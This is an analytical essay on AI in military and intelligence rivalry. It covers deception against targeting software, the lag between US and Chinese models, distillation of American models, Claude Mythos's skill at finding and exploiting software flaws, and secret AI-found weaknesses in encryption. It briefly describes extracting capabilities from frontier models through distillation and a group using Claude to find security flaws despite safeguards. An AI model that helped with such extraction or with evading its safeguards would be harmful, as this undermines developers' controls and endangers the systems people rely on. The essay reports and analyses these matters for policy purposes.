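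Suppose the finder's software flags 90% of real launchers and wrongly flags 10% of decoys. With nine decoys for every launcher, half of the objects it flags are decoys. If the hider fields ten times as many decoys, that share rises to 91%, and the finder must cut its error rate on decoys from 10% to 1% to bring it back to half. The outcome depends on whether adding decoys costs the hider less than reducing errors costs the finder.

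Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones along with its armed ones. Each carries a lens that reflects radar so that it looks like a Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that these decoys made up half of the swarms, and puts their price below $10,000. A Western interceptor costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. He also warns that software trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognise a known fake, so a decoy may work best the first few times. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, says he has seen deception work on people, but acknowledges that its effect on automated systems is his hypothesis.

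Edward Geist co-wrote both the RAND study and the 2019 War on the Rocks essay that called deception a promising military use of AI, so the two works are not independent support for the idea. The Chinese military (PLA) seems to have reached a similar view separately. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the PLA trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies the vehicles.

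Hiding probably works best where there is plenty of cover and the finder has to search from far away. A truck in a town or a launcher in a tunnel is much harder to find than a tank crossing a field under a drone. AI may also make both sides less certain of what they see. An American special operations leader warned in Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, that AI-enabled deception could make a large war more likely.

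### What matters when both sides have similar tools

When both sides have similar tools, deception and jamming become more valuable, because each side can gain more by disrupting the other's information than by slightly improving its own. Maurin's fake call needed only a radio and a listening enemy, and it worked more reliably the better the Russians were at intercepting signals. Jamming also favours the side that has its next alternative ready, whether that is a cable, a new frequency or a drone that can finish its flight without an operator.

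Private data also becomes more important when two armies can buy the same model but only one has records of what the other's vehicles look like under netting or in snow. Reuters reported that by late 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video. Such a collection is hard to copy but can be corrupted, and Probasco expects militaries to attack the data that an enemy's AI relies on. The Minab strike shows the risk, because one old database entry was enough to misdirect it, even without enemy interference.

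The number of weapons matters more when both sides can see the battlefield. The RAND study uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. Under this model, 300 fighters, each nine times as lethal as an opposing drone, have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. They would lose to 950 drones, which have a strength of 950², or 902,500, and about 300 drones would survive. A robotic fighter may cost 4.7 times less than a crewed one, so the price of 300 crewed fighters would buy about 1,400 robotic ones.

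The square law assumes that every weapon can find and aim at an enemy. If both sides have to fire blindly into an area, a different Lanchester model applies, in which strength is quality multiplied by number, not by number squared. The fighters then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950 and win easily. A side that relies on a few excellent weapons therefore has a strong reason to keep targets hard to find, while a side with many cheap ones has a reason to make them easy to find. Russia aims to build 1,000 Shaheds a day, according to Schmidt, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors last year.

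Human judgement is the hardest of these advantages to buy. The RAND study predicts that local commanders will still need freedom to decide how to carry out their orders, because they and headquarters each know things the other does not. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the biggest risk depends on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and checking was also the coalition's weakest step in 1991.

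## The gap between American and Chinese AI models

Scharre and Horowitz both expect rivals to catch up with commercial AI fairly quickly, and China's record so far supports them. By most independent estimates, the best Chinese models of 2026 could do roughly what American models could do four to eight months earlier. This lag is short considering how much more computing power American companies have. But even a short lag can give the leader a large advantage if AI is improving quickly.

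### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

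The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models itself and analyses the results like those of an exam. It assumes that every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then works out when the best American models first matched the Chinese model's ability. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a lag of six months for that model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. In cyber tasks, such as attacking software, GLM-5.2 lagged by only four months.

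DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro imply a lag of about two months. The difference from CAISI's estimate comes mostly from the choice of tests. In one mathematics contest V4 Pro scored 97% and the best American model 100%, so that test could hardly separate them. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to publish, while CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. Developers may also have trained their models on questions that resemble public benchmarks. Leech, in *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, raises the possibility that Chinese models do less well on unfamiliar tasks. CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the department that writes American export controls, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

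The lag also depends on the kind of work. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

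In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, found a much larger gap in hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in a browser's software. The best American models used an average of 20 of them to run code of their own choosing on the target, while K3 never managed to do so. The two countries' models might therefore seem equal for web design but not for intelligence work.

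Some of the smallest published gaps are percentages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. Such figures are hard to convert into months. If one model answers 99% of questions correctly and another 96%, the gap is three points, but the weaker model makes four times as many mistakes. Both models may also have mastered nearly everything in the test long ago.

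Before K3 appeared, American policymakers had relied on estimates that the gap was six to twelve months, according to Axios. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind. For most of 2025, the institute estimated six to ten months. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months. China Daily is a state newspaper, but it also quotes Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, on China's weaknesses in difficult reasoning and using software tools. CAISI found large gaps in similar areas.

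| Source of the estimate | Chinese models | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months (4 in cyber tasks) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
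| Zhang Yaqin | Leading models, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

Most of these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and CAISI's comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro did not include it. As a hypothetical example, if American companies finished their models four months before release and Chinese companies one month before, a public lag of six months would be a true lag of nine months (6 + 4 − 1). Outsiders know little about what Chinese companies or the Chinese state may be holding back.

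### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had introduced the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, but it did not publish its training method and hid the models' full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek had to work out its own method for training a model to reason. It started with V3, an ordinary language model it had already built. It repeatedly gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check, and rewarded correct answers. The model gradually learned to reason at greater length and check its own work, because this produced more correct answers. DeepSeek then published its method and the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

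Even on Epoch AI's index alone, China's lag can be four months or seven, depending on which American model one starts from. DeepSeek's R1 scores about 139 points. It came four months after o1-mini, which scores about 137, and one month after the full version of o1, which was released in December 2024 and scores about 143. DeepSeek's improved version of R1, from May 2025, was still just below o1. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in July, seven months after o1's release.

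R1 also took relatively little computing power to train. Epoch estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 85% of them to train V3, the model DeepSeek already had, and the rest to teach it to reason. Grok 3, which xAI announced a month later, took almost 90 times as many operations and scored about the same. These estimates exclude the experiments that led to the finished models.

OpenAI's announcement showed DeepSeek that training a model to reason was achievable and worth the effort, much as Hiroshima had shown Soviet physicists that an atomic bomb could be built. Unlike the physicists, DeepSeek already had most of what it needed, namely its V3 model and enough chips to improve it.

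Other Chinese companies soon built on DeepSeek's published work. By November 2025 the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed between April and July 2026, each from a different company, so China's progress no longer depends on any one of them. But the gap with American models has not closed steadily since R1. V4 Pro, released more than a year later, was about eight months behind.

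### Publication, distillation and theft

Published research helps every developer, including American ones. mtslive points out in *America First* that techniques from Chinese laboratories have become central to American models. Open-weight models spread abilities even faster, because a developer can start from a finished model. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, volunteers produced improved versions within weeks. Many of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so they help other countries catch up with China more than they help China catch up with the United States.

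Rivals can learn from the answers of American companies' best models even though the companies do not publish the models' weights. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the best answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. Distillation cannot give the student all of the teacher's abilities, but its developers can reuse each difficult answer after paying for it once.

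Elbaum (2026) calls distillation a major reason why the gap between American and Chinese models on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% (*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*). To show how cheap distillation can be, he cites a Stanford team that spent $600 in 2023 to teach a model to follow instructions. But Meta had already trained the model the team started with, so the $600 covered only the last step.

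American and Chinese officials disagree about distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason for China's progress. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

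Kimi K3 is evidence against the American official's view. Dean Ball of OpenAI said distillation could not explain the model's performance, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* His opinion carries extra weight because his employer has long attributed Chinese progress to distillation. But some Chinese companies seem to depend on it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective American safeguards against distillation.

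Distillation also requires access to the American model, however skilled the developer is. A developer usually has to wait until the American company releases a model before it can copy the model's answers, and it cannot copy from one that the company keeps private. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to use this limit by arranging exclusive access to important new models before their public release.

Someone who stole a model's weights could use the model as soon as they had enough chips to run it, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build an atomic bomb from the design Klaus Fuchs gave it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count espionage and smuggled chips among the ways in which China draws on American capabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge how much either has contributed, because successful thieves have good reason to keep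 quiet.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but China now depends less on people who trained in America. Nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. The share of top AI researchers who work at Chinese institutions rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. An American ban on hiring or visits would have little effect on researchers who never left China.

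### Computing power and export controls

The main obstacle for Chinese companies is a lack of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The gap was even wider for OpenAI. A company with less computing power can run fewer experiments and must train smaller models or train them for less time.

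Computing power matters after training too. If two countries had the same model but one had a tenth of the other's chips, that country could run only about a tenth as many copies. Its analysts could check fewer satellite images each day, and its programmers could search less software for flaws.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies could also rent powerful American chips in data centres outside China.

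A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up elsewhere, but it exempts many American companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

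Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Z.ai's delayed model could slip into 2027 for the same reason. These are predictions from anonymous sources about a rule that is only weeks old. Chinese companies may find other suppliers, use more Chinese chips or make their training more efficient.

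### Dotterrer's case against hoarding a lead

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that the United States cannot store up an advantage in AI. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but enriched uranium is hard to get, so only nine countries have built a bomb. The materials for AI are commercial products, and researchers publish the ideas in great detail. The main online archive of AI papers received about 12,500 in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. Dotterrer calls this "idea fluidity" and concludes that the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power and skilled people to put new ideas into service fastest.

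DeepSeek's R1 is evidence that ideas spread quickly. DeepSeek released it about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, a similar model, even though OpenAI had kept its method secret. American companies might therefore not have slowed DeepSeek much by publishing less.

His argument is weaker on computing power. He acknowledges that the largest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, but he considers export controls porous and short-lived, and the H200 decision is a good example. He adds that China has more than twice as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States and is expanding it much faster. But AI needs chips as well as electricity, and China Daily quotes Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, as saying that China still needs to catch up in high-end chips. Moonshot's fears also suggest that restrictions can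 hurt, at least for a while.

A rough calculation helps show how much ideas and chips each matter. Dotterrer writes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power could repeat the rival's latest training run after 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) without buying more chips. A company with a third of the computing power would need one year. The actual lag between American and Chinese models is closer to half a year.

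Chinese developers must therefore be making up much of the difference through methods such as distillation, unusually efficient engineering and renting chips abroad. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, so the gap in computing power used for training may be smaller than the gap in spending. On this evidence, Dotterrer is right that a large advantage in chips does not give the United States a lead of many years. That advantage may still be an important reason why no Chinese model has taken the overall lead.

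### Why a constant lag can mean a growing advantage

The capability gap depends on how fast AI improves as well as on the lag in months. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader's models are 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as those of a follower *L* months behind. With a lag of six months, the leader's models are twice as capable if capability doubles every six months and eight times as capable if it doubles every two months.

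| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a 6-month lag | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 8 times |

A follower could halve its lag and still fall further behind. If the lag shrank from six months to three while the doubling time fell from six months to two, the leader's advantage would grow from 2 times to 2.8 times.

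A common measure of AI capability is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. If this length doubled every four months and the follower were six months behind, the leader's models could do eight-hour tasks when the follower's could do tasks of a little under three hours.

The practical value of that advantage depends on the task. Both sides could do a job that takes a person one hour. Only the leader could do one that takes a person six hours, until the follower caught up about four months later. The leader therefore has a series of temporary monopolies on particular tasks. A four-month monopoly could be long enough for a hacker to exploit but would be of little use to a slow-moving army.

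The monopolies would get shorter if the follower reduced its lag, but not just because AI improved faster. If the lag stays at six months, the leader's models can do each new task six months before the follower's, and faster progress increases the number of tasks that only the leader's models can do at any given time.

Progress at the frontier may have sped up in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and by 8 points on its index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take seven months. Gaining 8 points in four months would require a pace of 24 points a year. The lag may therefore have shortened mainly because the leading models were improving faster, while the difference in ability stayed large. This evidence is weak because new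 models arrive at irregular intervals and one strong release can change the averages considerably.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI did enough of this work to triple the speed of progress, a doubling time of six months would fall to two months. A six-month lag would then mean an 8-fold gap instead of a 2-fold one.

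The follower would get similar help once its own models were good enough. If it repeated each of the leader's steps six months later, the lag would stay the same, but the leader's advantage would grow while the leader's progress was accelerating. The advantage would stop growing when the leader's pace levelled off, and shrink if the leader then slowed down while the follower was still progressing fast.

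Research might speed up much less than the models' coding ability suggests, because some of the work is hard to accelerate. Suppose researchers spend a quarter of their time waiting for training runs and experiments to finish, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. Research as a whole would then be 1/(0.25 + 0.75/10), or about 3.1, times as fast. If they spend half their time waiting, it would be only 1.8 times as fast, so a doubling time of six months would fall to 3.3 months, and a six-month lag would amount to a factor of 3.5.

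Computing power is the most obvious limit of this kind. More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, so the American advantage in chips could matter more once AI does the research. Progress could also slow because the easier discoveries come first, because power stations and chip factories take years to build, or because companies decide to spend more time on safety.

If American companies did slow down, China might not simply catch up. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish the AI capabilities China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it gets from the United States, for example through distillation. The second kind would improve more slowly as progress in American models slowed. Chinese companies that rely on their own research would keep making progress, and Kimi K3 suggests that some of them could get quite far.

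American companies could also keep their strongest research models for internal use, which would make a growing lead more likely. Chinese developers could not distil these models, so the lag might increase as the doubling time fell. If the lag rose from six months to nine while the doubling time fell from six months to three, the leader's advantage would grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 8. Stealing the weights would then be far more valuable, and a single successful theft could remove most of the lead at once.

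## Claude Mythos and the advantage in cyber intelligence

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Intelligence services want this ability because so many state secrets are stored on computers or sent between them. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model within two weeks of the announcement, which gave the United States a better chance of reading other countries' secrets.

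### What the model could do

An attacker must find a weakness in a program, then work out how to exploit it, for instance to run commands on someone else's machine. Anthropic reported large gains in both skills with Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, with almost no human guidance. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

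*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's testing institute (AISI), describes a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, though a stronger version of the model later succeeded in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending these networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

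Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, gives the best public estimate of the lead. Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025 and measured how far Mythos Preview lay above it. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had called the two models equal were relying on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests in which both models scored close to the maximum.

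The index mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch's evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds them was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for up to $100 million of use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

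This pattern helps spies more than defenders, because a spy needs a working exploit to collect any information through a flaw, while a programmer can often repair the flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic held the model back because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, including to attackers. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own software and repair them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software had the same access. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and one of the partners, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. In October 2026 Anthropic began letting qualified security professionals apply for one of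 three levels of access to its best models.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a "durable advantage" and the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. These aims partly conflict because Chinese government offices use systems based on Linux, so fixing a flaw in Linux can close a way into Chinese networks as well as American ones.

### How intelligence agencies regarded it

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA had access to Mythos even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt the model to intelligence work. That figure comes from anonymous sources in a Financial Times article, which Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) summarises. It was unclear whether the NSA was already using the model in offensive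 operations.

The fullest account is a New York Times article from August, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials said that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said that ending its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

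The phrase implies that rivals have a similar weapon or soon will. If they don't, the United States would have lost an opportunity by giving up Mythos, but would not have been left exposed. The defensive case for keeping the model is stronger. Senior NSA officials argued that repairing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) relays a report that the NSA also found several flaws in its own networks when it tried Mythos on them. This partly answers AISI's doubts about well-defended systems, although a test with the owner's permission may be much easier than an unnoticed break-in from abroad.

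In a speech on 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said it "would not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). The comparison conveys how seriously he took them, but it is misleading about how they work. A state can test a nuclear bomb to deter an enemy and its other bombs will still work, whereas a state that reveals how it reads a rival's messages will soon be unable to read them.

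Slow procurement can use up a short lead. According to Ratcliffe, before he took office the CIA needed up to 24 months to buy a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security. A seven-month lead would have run out long before the agency could use it. He aims to complete most purchases within six months, which would still use up nearly all of that lead. The NSA avoided this delay because it was among the first organisations to receive the model.

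*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen warned that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. He also did not mention China's own hacking. American officials blame China for two large campaigns against American communications networks and utilities, but Beijing routinely denies hacking.

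### Why the advantage uses itself up

An intelligence service that finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it secret or report it. If the service keeps it secret, it can use the flaw to collect intelligence until the rival finds it, replaces the software or notices the intrusion. Reporting the flaw leads to a repair that protects everyone who installs it, including the rival. The choice is difficult because both sides use much of the same software, so a flaw that gives access to a Chinese network often gives access to American networks too.

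The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years before telling Microsoft. It disclosed the flaw after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its method for exploiting it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Many organisations had not installed it by May, when an attack that the United States and Britain attributed to North Korea used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

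AI affects both how fast a service finds flaws and how fast it loses them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service finds two useful flaws a month and loses 2% of its stock each month because others repair them. Its stock will settle at 2/0.02, or 100 flaws. If it then gets a new model that nobody else has and finds ten a month, it will have about 153 after seven months. If everyone else then gets an equally good model and the losses also rise fivefold, to 10% a month, the stock will fall back towards 10/0.1, or 100. The service will then have to find five times as many flaws as it first did to maintain the same stock, and the average flaw will last ten months instead of fifty.

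An intelligence service has less reason to keep a software flaw secret when a rival is likely to find it sooner. The service can expect to gather less intelligence from the flaw, and its own country's networks are at greater risk.

Project Glasswing raised the losses from the start, because companies were repairing their software while the NSA was looking for ways into foreign networks. But repairs have been slow. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Large companies can work much faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security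 Flaws* (2026). Many open-source programs, however, depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report and write a repair that doesn't break anything else.

Reported flaws can still be exploited until someone repairs them, and more people know about them than before they were reported. A spy who stole the list could use it immediately. The backlog of unrepaired flaws therefore prolongs the advantage of any state with good enough AI, whether or not that state found the flaws first.

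By September, reports of flaws had reached record levels, but Martin notes that cyberattacks had not risen in proportion. This is reassuring about crime and sabotage, but it is weaker evidence about espionage, because victims may not discover a theft of secrets for years.

### How soon others caught up

If the rest of the industry had kept to Epoch's earlier trend, it would have reached Mythos Preview's April level around November 2026, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027. The lead could therefore be as short as three months, which may be enough time for an intelligence service to carry out one operation, or as long as thirteen, which could be enough for dozens.

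China probably needed longer to match Mythos than the general lag between American and Chinese models suggests. The British estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models would put a Chinese equivalent between August and November. But in July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in what appears to be the same simulation, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6 and five fewer than Mythos Preview. By this measure, the strongest Chinese model tested that summer was roughly where American models had been just before Mythos.

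The ability to find flaws seems to have spread sooner, if small open models can indeed recognise some of those that Mythos Preview found.

People in China can also use American models directly. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The company identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A state that cannot yet build such a model may therefore get some of the benefit by using someone else's, if it can get past the safeguards.

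Restricting Mythos made both this and distillation harder. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models. In June the American government barred all foreigners from Mythos, including some of the engineers who had developed it, but lifted the ban two weeks later.

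### The cryptography findings of November 2026

Most software flaws are mistakes in particular programs, but encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A method for solving one of them could expose every system that depends on it. AI produced two sets of findings of this kind in 2026, and Anthropic published one set and kept the other secret.

The published findings, from 30 November, concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These American encryption standards are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most older methods. Anthropic's main result was a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. An independent panel of cryptographers, which had received the results two weeks earlier, published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day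 as the findings.

The panel found that the attack mainly affects how security grows with size. These lattices consist of components of size *n*. For a fixed number of components, the number of quantum operations the attack needs grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), or 2^((log *n*)²) with base-2 logarithms. Leaving constants aside, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent only from 64 to 81. If the number of operations grew exponentially with *n*, the exponent would double. Larger components therefore add little protection, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and add more components, which makes the new attack require many more operations. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

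The panel expects the attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far less effort. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise told organisations to keep to their timetables, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

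The secret findings affect encryption already in use. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards because AI companies had reported "recent discoveries" to the government. Three American agencies said in a joint statement that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

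Three days after the NSA's warning, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing this work with the government since the summer. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

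VandeHei also reports that the government asked the companies to pause the research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

### What a secret break is worth

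Publishing a break in an encryption method warns the rival, and the break loses most of its value once users change their encryption. If the break is kept secret, it could expose messages for as long as the rival keeps using the old method, which may be a long time because encryption is built into so many systems. The American government's deadline for changing its own encryption is 2030, which an executive order brought forward from 2035.

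An intelligence service that learns to break a form of encryption can also read messages it recorded years earlier. A software flaw, by contrast, no longer gives access once the company has repaired it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the risk as an inequality. If messages have to stay secret for *x* years and changing the encryption takes *y* years, a break within *x* + *y* years will expose some of them too early. If messages are sensitive for ten years and the change takes four, a break thirteen years from now would still expose some sensitive messages.

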